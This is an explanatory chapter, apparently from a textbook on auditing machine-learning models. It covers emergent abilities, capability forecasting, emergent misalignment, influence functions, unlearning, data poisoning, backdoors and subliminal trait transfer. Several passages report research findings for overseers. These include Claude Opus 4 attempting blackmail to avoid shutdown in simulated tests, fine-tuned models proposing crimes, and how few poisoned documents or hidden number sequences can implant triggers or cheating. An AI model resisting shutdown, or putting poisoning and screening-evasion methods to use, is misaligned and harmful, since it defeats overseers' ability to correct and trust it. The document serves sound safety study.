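In 2022 Wei and colleagues collected dozens of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic such as three-digit addition until they reached 13 billion parameters. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance. Its developers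 suggested that the model's design might be at fault, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change of design.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers had scored the answers. Suppose an answer has L digits and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

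probability that the whole answer is right = p^L

expected number of wrong digits = L(1 − p)

For five-digit answers, steady improvement in p looks sudden by the first measure and steady by the second:

| Probability of getting one digit right | Whole answer right | Expected wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

The first model would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions, even though it has some ability to do the task.

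The team tested this on four models of the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens instead of by whether the whole answer was correct, the jumps turned into gradual improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. The team also created sudden "abilities" in image networks by choosing a harsh enough score.

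This was a strong argument about many published graphs, but Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that it did not show that every ability develops gradually. Wei and colleagues had already noted that loss on six of their tasks improved before accuracy did, but that this could not be used to predict the scale at which accuracy would rise. An all-or-nothing score may also be the right one for an overseer, because a program with one wrong line may not run at all, and an attack that is 90% complete may do no harm.

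Later experiments found real jumps that remain when the scoring method changes. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, took a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and retrained it 80 times on a mixture that included 10% multiple-choice questions. Some copies scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required format. The rest scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The two clusters remained when the team measured loss instead of accuracy. With 1.5 billion parameters, the copies consistently scored around 25% or higher. In related experiments on addition, a run's chance of success rose fairly smoothly with model size, so a graph based on one run per size could show a jump whose position depended partly on luck.

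Both sides were therefore partly right. A developer can remove some surprises by using a finer-grained score and more test questions, and others by training several copies of the model, though few developers can afford to do that with a large model.

### Forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Forecasting improved more for some tasks than for others. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 improved predictably as the loss fell. On others, scores jumped, fell, rose before falling, or showed no trend. Some tasks were predictable in one study but not in another that used slightly different models and question formats.

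Five months later, a team at Apple reported better results from a formula that skips the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted accuracy Q directly from C, the amount of computing used in training:

−ln Q = A/C^α

The constants A and α differ between tasks. If each tenfold increase in computing halves the left-hand side, for example, accuracy rises from 50% to 71% and then to 84%. The team fitted the formula to smaller models and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing. Across 12 benchmarks, the average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on school mathematics problems. But they fitted each curve only to models that already scored at least 5 points above chance, so the method can forecast how an ability will grow once it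 is visible but not when a new one will appear.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a trained network instead of a fixed formula to forecast a model's later task scores from the first 20% of its training run. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a standard formula, even though the team gave the formula the true future loss. The network also worked on some kinds of model that it had not been trained on. An overseer who relies on its forecasts has a second network to check.

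A finished model's scores depend only partly on its pretraining. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used several thousand models adjusted after pretraining to estimate the score that only the top 2% exceed for a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, curves fitted to older models also held for newer ones to within about 2 percentage points. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the curve because developers got more out of the same amount of pretraining. A limit on pretraining compute would therefore not have capped mathematical ability.

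People have also forecast the best score that any company's model would reach. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the predictions of 421 survey respondents with the results at the end of the year.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
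| Cybersecurity competitions (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used a statistical trend instead of opinion and made almost the same mistake on software faults, forecasting 87%. Of the five benchmarks, the survey's median forecast was furthest off on cybersecurity, where progress matters a great deal for safety. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance to OpenAI raising its rating of the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear misuse to "high" during the year, which it did.

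All these forecasts concern tests that already existed. They are little help in predicting an ability that nobody has thought to test for, or a change in how a model uses the abilities it has.

### Training on insecure code

The clearest example of such a change came in 2025, when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, a result they called emergent misalignment.

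In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they made three sets of 6,000 answers, one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. They then asked the fine-tuned models 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed an intention to harm or control people or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

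All the sets of wrong answers produced broad misalignment and none of the correct sets did, which rules out fine-tuning in itself, or the subject of the questions, as the cause. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree as the version with it. The effect also appeared when the team trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A single score per answer contains far less information than a written example, so the team suspects that the training drew on something already present in the model.

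The effect does not require a large model. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner and colleagues got misaligned answers 40% of the time from models with 14 billion parameters, while 99% of the answers remained coherent. The effect does depend on the training data. When the data mixed right and wrong answers, broad misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code, 75% had to be wrong. Models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks scored zero for misalignment on the 44 questions, although they became more deceptive in other tests.

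Correct data may also cause misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on answers from an online chemistry forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones caused some too. An overseer therefore can't assume that screening a dataset for errors will prevent misalignment.

### Competing explanations

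To find the cause, Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They found ten directions in its representation that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding this direction to the original GPT-4o's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models largely suppressed the behaviour. They propose that pretraining on human writing teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens a malicious one because this makes such code more likely and so lowers the loss. On this account, the model misbehaves in other contexts because the same character is active there too.

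These interventions suggest that the direction helps cause the behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four models with public weights. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

Other work suggests that this account is incomplete. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that in one model, fine-tuning a small set of added weights moved the representation towards the malicious character, while fine-tuning all the weights moved it away. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. Misaligned models that answered questionnaires in assigned roles chose more extreme ratings and were less consistent. *Emergent Misalignment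 Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a rival account by Wyse and colleagues, in which the models adopt no character but follow instructions more readily and perceive hostile intent in the user's question. Each explanation could be right for some models and training methods, so an overseer should not yet treat the absence of one "toxic" feature as proof that a model is safe.

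### How a narrow change spreads

All these accounts depend on different tasks sharing parameters. A small example shows how sharing alone can spread a change. Let the score for a harmful answer be

a + s for a question about code

b + s for a question about life

where a and b each affect one subject and s affects both. Suppose both harmful answers start with a probability of 1%, which corresponds to a score of −4.6. A developer then trains the model only on harmful answers about code. The code score depends equally on a and s, so gradient descent raises both by the same amount. When the code score has risen by 8, harmful code has a probability of 97%. By then s has risen by 4, and harmful advice about life has a probability of 36%, although the training data contained no such advice. Raising a alone would have fitted the data just as well, but nothing in the loss favours that solution.

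In a real network, one small step of training on a case x changes the output for another case x′ by approximately

−η × ∂L/∂f(x) × ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

The last product is the similarity function from the discussion of lazy networks. It is large when the two outputs depend on the same parameters in the same way, even if a person would see no connection between the questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifted the network's activity in similar directions for the training questions and for unrelated test questions. They also cite Soligo and colleagues, who found that training reaches a broadly misaligned solution more easily than a narrow one.

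A repair can also spread through this sharing. Wang and colleagues took the model they had trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct health advice for 35 steps. Only 0.5% of its answers to the 44 questions were still misaligned. However, it remained more likely to write insecure code than a copy repaired with correct code, so a good result on general questions did not prove that the original fault was gone.

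A scorecard shares parameters as well, but its form limits how far a mistake can spread. Suppose faulty records from one branch lead the lender to raise the penalty for a short credit history from 10 points to 25. Every customer with a short history, at every branch, then loses another 15 points, and nobody else's score changes. The scorecard only produces scores, so the mistake can't affect any other behaviour. It may harm thousands of people, but the lender can list them all and calculate the effect on each.

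### Depth and generality

Much of this contrast is between narrow and general models rather than between shallow and deep ones. The 2012 image network learned its own features, but it could only return probabilities for a fixed list of categories. Training it on mislabelled leopards might make it worse at recognising other cats, but could not make it recommend a crime. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no sudden jumps in the abilities of image networks, except those they created themselves through their choice of scoring method.

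A deep network with fixed outputs can still learn unpredictable features. The pneumonia network's features, for example, may have encoded which hospital the patient was in, though nobody had asked for this. But unless someone attaches a new output layer, such information can affect the output only by raising or lowering a probability whose meaning is known. Tabular foundation models are less restricted, because they can take on tasks that their developers never saw, but they still return only a category or a number.

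A general system without depth does not produce the same surprises either. A classical program can generate text from a table of how often each word follows the two before it. Its output is as open-ended as a language model's, but the program has no shared features, so changing the counts for programming words could not alter its medical advice.

A lender that uses a language model can recover some of the advantage of fixed outputs by accepting only "approve", "refuse" or "refer to a person". There are then as few possible errors as with logistic regression, but they have more possible causes, because the choice between those words still depends on everything the model has learned, including from any fine-tuning on an unrelated subject.

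## Tracing a model's behaviour to its training data

When a model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggests robbing a bank, an overseer will want to know which training examples led to that answer. The most direct test is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes. A short formula gives the result for linear regression without retraining. Retraining a large network takes too much compute, and the available alternatives only approximate the result.

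### Leaving out one case

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of features, and training picks the weights with the lowest total squared error. For one training case, let e be the residual, which is the label minus the prediction. Let h be the leverage, which is how much the prediction for that case would rise if its own label rose by 1. If the model had never seen the case, its error on it would have been

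e / (1 − h)

The simplest linear regression has only a constant, and it predicts the average of the labels. The average of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4, so the label 10 has a residual of 6. Raising that label to 11 would raise the average by 0.25, so its leverage is 0.25. The formula divides the residual by one minus the leverage, which gives 6 / 0.75 = 8. Refitting without the 10 gives the same result, because the average of the other three labels is 2, and 10 − 2 = 8.

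To prove the formula, let y be the label of the case and p the prediction from a model trained without it. If we kept the case but changed its label to p, training would return the same model, because it already fits the other cases as well as possible and makes no error on this one. Changing the label back from p to y raises the prediction by h(y − p). The residual e is therefore (1 − h)(y − p), and dividing by 1 − h gives y − p = e/(1 − h).

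The leverages depend only on the features and add up to the number of coefficients. With four coefficients and 10,000 customers, the average leverage is 0.0004, so a typical customer barely affects their own prediction. An auditor can compute all 10,000 leave-one-out errors from a single fit and pick out the few customers with unusually high leverage.

Other classical models have no such formula, but retraining them usually takes little compute. Logistic regression training is convex, so each refit has a single best solution. Removing a customer with a weight of zero from a support vector machine's training data doesn't change the model. A decision tree may change completely, as it did when the lender corrected one label, but a computer can rebuild it in moments.

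Copies of a neural network trained on identical data can, by chance, give different outputs in many cases, so retraining once without a particular example could not show what that example had contributed. A researcher would have to compare many copies trained with the example to many trained without it.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining. Statisticians developed them mainly for small linear models, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them to deep learning. For a training example z and a test case t, the estimate is

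change in the loss on t from removing z ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(t) · H⁻¹∇L(z)

The term ∇L(z) lists the derivatives of the loss on z with respect to every parameter. It is usually large when the model fits z badly, which gives z more influence on the parameters. H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Multiplying ∇L(z) by the inverse of H gives an estimated shift of the parameters, which is largest in the directions where the loss rises least. ∇L(t) converts that shift into a change in the loss on the test case. The factor 1/n appears because each example makes up one nth of the average loss.

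For the average m of 1, 2, 3 and 10, with a loss of ½(y − m)² on each number, the derivative for the 10 is −6 and H is 1. The estimated shift from removing the 10 is −6/4 = −1.5, which gives a new average of 2.5, but the true new average is 2. The estimated shift is too small because it ignores the change in H when the example is removed. The difference is negligible when the example has low leverage.

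In logistic regression on images of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining. They also used influence functions to find the cause of a fault in a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. The training data included 24 children under 10, three of whom had been readmitted. The team deleted 20 of the 21 who hadn't been, leaving three readmissions among four children, and the new model misjudged many children in the test set. Its coefficients were all readable but didn't reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child. But when the team traced the prediction for one misjudged child back to the training data, the four remaining children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

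The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a smooth, strictly convex loss. Networks violate each part of this assumption. Many different settings can fit the data equally well, in which case H may have no inverse. Developers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum, so the loss may curve downwards in some directions. ReLU also has a kink at zero, where the second derivative doesn't exist.

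Koh and Liang nevertheless found a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual changes for a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters. They checked the 100 most influential examples and measured the actual change by continuing to train from the finished weights. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a fresh training run without the example would have produced.

### Influence in language models

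*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The Hessian of the largest model would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so the paper approximated it by treating the layers as independent and building each layer's part from two much smaller tables. It also added a constant to the curvature in every direction so that the approximation could be inverted.

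With these changes, the method instead estimates how the weights would shift if a training sequence counted for slightly more while a penalty kept the weights and outputs close to their present values. The estimates agreed well with this shift in the team's tests, but the shift may differ from the effect of retraining. The team expects the method to miss large reorganisations of a network during training.

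The team scored each training sequence by how much an extra copy would raise the log-probability of a given answer. An extra copy of a sequence with a score of 1 would multiply the answer's probability by e, about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no sequence scored above 1 in a set of eight answers the team examined. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence. If the same held for a corpus of 100 million sequences, an auditor who read the million most influential ones would account for at best about half of that influence.

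Some results are still informative, such as those for an answer in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training sequences only shared phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing". For the largest model, they included a scene in which a spaceship's crew must leave behind its computer, Hal, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. The team takes this as evidence that such answers come from imitation rather than sophisticated planning. But the team analysed smaller models than the one that gave the answer, and looked only at pretraining.

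Later tests have been less encouraging. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. They attribute this to errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged and, most fundamentally, that a change in parameters need not correspond to a change in behaviour. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, 2025) compared attribution methods on selecting training data, filtering toxic or biased text and tracing facts. No method was best at all three tasks, and simpler baselines were sometimes competitive.

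A fair test of attribution methods needs examples whose effects the researchers already know. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) creates them by fine-tuning models on invented facts, which the models can't have learned anywhere else. The methods did worse when several documents contained the same fact or when similar but irrelevant documents were present, both of which are normal on the web. Much of the problem came from averaging scores over a whole document when only a few tokens mattered. Counting only the highest-scoring tokens let the methods find 35 to 72 percentage points more of the true sources.

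Attribution methods can also disagree about the same model. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared methods based on gradients, internal activity and surface similarity, and found little agreement between the scores from different kinds of method. An overseer who receives a list of documents said to be responsible for a behaviour should ask which method produced it, and whether retraining the model without those documents changed the behaviour.

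Developers sometimes make broader claims. In simulated tests in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being shut down. Palat reports in *Did internet's 'evil AI' stories shape Claude's blackmail behaviour?* that Anthropic believes the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. This is plausible, and it fits the influential sequences that Grosse and colleagues found. Pretraining one model with such text and another without it would test the claim directly.

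### Deleting an example

A customer may ask the lender to delete their record. Deleting it from the training data does not change the trained model, so researchers have developed methods, called machine unlearning, to remove the record's effect on the model too.

You can remove a value from an average if you have stored the total and the count. Subtracting 10 from a total of 16 and 1 from a count of 4 leaves 6/3 = 2, the same result as recalculating from the remaining values. Linear regression works the same way, because the fit depends only on sums of products of the table's columns. A regression with four coefficients needs 14 such sums. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), Cao and Yang introduced the idea of unlearning with a method that updates a small number of sums.

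Logistic regression has no such sums, but one step of Newton's method comes close to the result of retraining without the deleted customer. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) describes this step, which uses the curvature of the loss on the remaining data. For the average, it divides −6 by 3, the count of remaining numbers, and gives the exact shift of −2, where the influence function gave −1.5. In logistic regression a small error remains, which might reveal something about the deleted customer. To mask this error, the lender adds a random term to the loss during the original training. The lender can then guarantee, within stated limits, that the updated model is statistically hard to distinguish from one trained without that customer. The computation grows with the cube of the number of features, so the step is easy with four features but impractical for a network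 with millions of weights.

Networks can use a different approach, described in *Machine Unlearning* (2019):

1. The developer splits the data into separate shards, divides each shard into slices and trains one model per shard.
2. Each model receives its slices one after another, and the developer saves its parameters before adding each slice.
3. In use, the system combines the predictions of all the models.
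4. To delete an example, the developer goes back to the parameters saved before its slice and retrains that one model from there.

With 10,000 customers in ten shards, deleting one customer's record means retraining one model on at most 1,000 customers. Ten random deletions would affect six or seven of the ten models, so the saving shrinks if the lender handles requests in batches. Each model also learns from only a tenth of the data. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning*, accuracy holds up on simple tasks, but complex ones need additional methods, such as starting with a pretrained network. If the deleted record was also in the pretraining data, retraining the shard's model from that network won't fully remove the record's influence.

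With a tabular foundation model, the lender can completely remove the influence of one of its own customers by leaving that customer's row out of the input, because the lender's data never changed the model's parameters. The lender can't remove the influence of the tables used in pretraining.

Retraining a large language model for each removal request is impractical, so developers usually fine-tune it to make the unwanted material less likely while preserving its other abilities. The evidence that this lasts is weak. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) found that knowledge which seemed forgotten after a single question often came back when they asked the model to correct itself or continued the conversation. Stronger unlearning resisted this better, but often by making the model's behaviour rigid without erasing the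 knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) studies how further fine-tuning restores what a developer tried to remove. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, that current evaluations can't establish that a removal will survive later updates.

Even perfect deletion may not achieve what the customer wants. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) found that similar examples left in the data can preserve a deleted example's effect even when the model is retrained from scratch. If the lender deletes a customer's record but keeps a near-duplicate from another branch, the model may treat that customer exactly as before. An overseer should therefore check whether a deletion rule covers one record or everything the model learned about a person.

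### Text that a model can repeat

Models differ in how much of their training data they store. The lender's four coefficients take up 256 bits at standard precision, far too few to store the records of 10,000 customers. A support vector machine with an exponential similarity function needs the complete records of some training customers to make a prediction, so anyone who has the model file also has those records. Large networks are in between. They contain no list of training examples, but the networks that reproduced random labels had clearly stored a great deal about individual photographs.

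In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of word-for-word passages of training data from GPT-2, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. They later found that language models repeat more of their training text when the model is larger, when the text occurs more often in the data, and when the prompt quotes more of the passage. Removing duplicates before training should therefore reduce memorisation, though a model can memorise a passage for other reasons.

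Such tests can prove that a model has memorized a passage but not that it hasn't, since another prompt might produce it. Text reproduced from the training data is the easiest output to trace, because anyone with access to the corpus can search for it. Most answers don't match any document. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread widely across training sequences, which suggests that typical behaviour does not come from memorizing a handful of them.

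### How many poisoned documents are enough

When influence is spread so widely, a few bad documents in a vast corpus often do little harm to a model's average behaviour, but an attacker may want to change only its response to one rare input. Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion of harmful training examples. It often aims to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

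Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

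The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with public weights, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

A linear model suggests a possible reason. Suppose m poisoned rows have a mark that no clean row has, and their labels are higher by c than the other columns predict. If the clean rows fix the other coefficients and training adds a penalty of λ times the square of the mark's coefficient to the total squared error, that coefficient becomes

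mc / (m + λ)

With m = 250 and λ = 50, this is 0.83c whether there are 10,000 clean rows or 10 million. The clean rows never contain the mark, so they provide no evidence against it. In the lender's table, the mark would be a named column, and an auditor could see that only 250 rows use it. A trigger is harder to find in a corpus of text because it could be any phrase.

Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, and did not test whether the backdoors survive the training that turns a pretrained model into a safe assistant. Further training on clean data slowly weakened one backdoor. Poisoning without a rare trigger may also behave differently. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested poisoning through posts in public discussions that favoured one of two named things. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40%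 of the resulting bias, but models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that sensitivity to poisoning also depends on how far training has progressed. Overseers shouldn't treat 250 documents as a general threshold, but they also shouldn't take a low percentage of bad data as evidence of safety.

### Clean data that strengthens the poison

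Adding clean data can even make an attack work. In the main experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a language model told to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. A copy fine-tuned on the same lists plus 100,000 written for other users without the German instruction answered Michael in German 72% of the time, but never answered other users in German.

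They found the effect in other settings too. The table gives rates with the trigger present.

| Poisoned examples | Behaviour measured | Poisoned examples only | With clean examples mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Obsolete bird names | Answering like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Cheating on graded tasks | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
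| Mislabelled handwritten digits | Reading other digits as a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a penalized linear regression. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the data don't show which of them predicts the behaviour. Suppose the task feature has value 3 and the trigger feature has value 1. The smallest coefficients that give a total of 1 are 0.3 for the task and 0.1 for the trigger, so the trigger alone contributes only 0.1. Clean examples, which have the task but neither the trigger nor the behaviour, push the task's coefficient to 0 and the trigger's to 1.

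The contrast with clean data is not always necessary. In one run with 100,000 poisoned lists, a different model learned to answer in German without it. But the results mean an auditor can't clear a dataset by training a test model on it alone. The test has to use the mixture the developer will use.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

The German experiment relied on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025. They told a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and removed any output that contained anything else. A "student" model fine-tuned on the numbers came to prefer owls too. The preference did not pass between models built on different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen.

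A short calculation suggests why a shared base matters. Let the teacher's weights differ from the base model's by a small amount δ, and let J be the table of derivatives of the outputs on some input with respect to the weights. The teacher's output differs from the base model's by about Jδ. One small training step towards that output moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this move and δ is

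δ · ηJᵀJδ = η‖Jδ‖²

This is never negative, so the student's weights do not move away from the teacher's, even if the input has nothing to do with owls. The argument does not apply to a model with a different base, because its derivatives are different. The argument also does not guarantee that the student will show any particular trait.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trace it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at intermediate numbers of added weights and disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also depended on context. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the opening instructions matched those used in training and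 in 12.9% without any instructions, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning.

Four months later, *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that more than simple preferences can pass this way. A student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. Training on number sequences from a teacher steered to cheat at computer chess raised a student's rate of attempted hacking from 10.9% to 58.3%. These experiments also used LoRA, so they don't contradict the finding about full fine-tuning. But many developers use LoRA, and the channel can still be a problem for overseers who have to rule it out, even if attackers can't rely on it.

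Traits may also pass between models under more conditions than the first experiments suggested. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different base models when the training questions covered a broad range of subjects. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trait passed from a judge to a student through the judge's scores alone. The student trained only on its own answers, so there was no text by the judge to screen. Researchers are working on detection, but *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that one proposed defence stops the student from showing the trait but not from learning it.

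### What reading and documentation can establish

The lender can check each of its 10,000 rows against its own records and calculate how much each one affects the model. At this scale, documentation can reveal a fault before training. A note that the label "pneumonia" was far more common at one hospital than at another would have warned a reader about the shortcut in the X-ray data. But checking every row can't show that future customers will resemble past ones.

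A fine-tuning set of 6,000 answers is also short enough for a team to read. A reader will catch insecure code or bad medical advice, but not a preference hidden in numbers. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. The documentation should therefore record facts that the examples don't show, such as which model wrote them, which base model it came from, who or what scored the answers, and which other data the developer mixed in. At this scale, an auditor can also test the data's effect directly by fine-tuning several copies of the model with the suspect data and several without it.

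A pretraining corpus is too large for anyone to read. At 250 words a minute, one person would need almost 1,500 years without a break to read the 260 billion tokens used for the largest model in the poisoning study. Random sampling can find common problems but usually misses rare ones. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, a sample of 10,000 documents from that corpus has about a 1% chance of including any of 250 poisoned ones. Documentation can still show where the text came from, which filters the developer applied, and whether it tried to remove duplicates, private records and benchmark questions. These facts help an auditor decide what to test, but the auditor still has to examine the trained model to learn how it behaves.

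## Reading the inside of a model

An auditor can study a trained model from outside, by testing its outputs, or from inside, by working out how it computes them. For some classical models, studying the inside takes only a few minutes.

### Models that fit on a page

Suppose the lender's scorecard gives 25 points for a balance above $2,000 and 10 for a short credit history, and the lender refuses anyone with more than 30. An applicant with both scores 35, so the lender refuses the loan. Some laws require lenders to give reasons for a refusal, and the loan officer can read both reasons from the scorecard. The officer can also see that paying the balance down to $2,000 would cut the score to 10.

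In a short decision tree, the reasons for a prediction are the tests along the path to it. A tree with three levels of tests sorts applicants into at most eight groups, one of which might be "balance above $1,500, not a student, income below $30,000". Short trees and scorecards are both coarse. For example, a customer gets 25 points on the scorecard for owing $2,001 but none for owing $2,000.

A generalized additive model keeps the sum but replaces the points with curves:

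z = b₀ + f₁(balance) + f₂(income) + f₃(student)

In an additive model, training can bend each input's curve to fit the data, and graphs of the three curves show everything the model does. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. With curves that bend, the income curve can fall steeply up to $50,000 and then stay flat, so a loan officer doesn't have to add a column for the shortfall below that amount.

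Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted such curves with boosted trees in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Each tree tests a single feature, so any number of trees that test age add up to one staircase-shaped curve. The team then added a few terms that each depend on two features, which a reader can view as heat maps. They also shifted every curve to average zero over the training patients. A height above zero therefore means more risk than average, and a person can delete one curve without biasing the predictions as a whole.

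In their model of death from pneumonia, an average patient has a z of about −2.1, or a risk of 11%. Being 86 years old adds 0.35 to z, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. For a patient with both, if all the other curves are at zero, z is −0.75 and the risk is 32%.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients.

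The reason was a rule that another method, which learns readable rules, had found in the data: patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home without the care that had kept them alive.

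The networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The team knew how to fix this, for example by retraining them without asthmatic patients, but it could not list what else the networks had learned. They might have treated pregnancy as a sign of low risk for the same reason. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the team could correct it by changing one coefficient.

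Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features. They also predicted which patients of a large hospital would return within 30 days of leaving. The table gives the AUC on test patients.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
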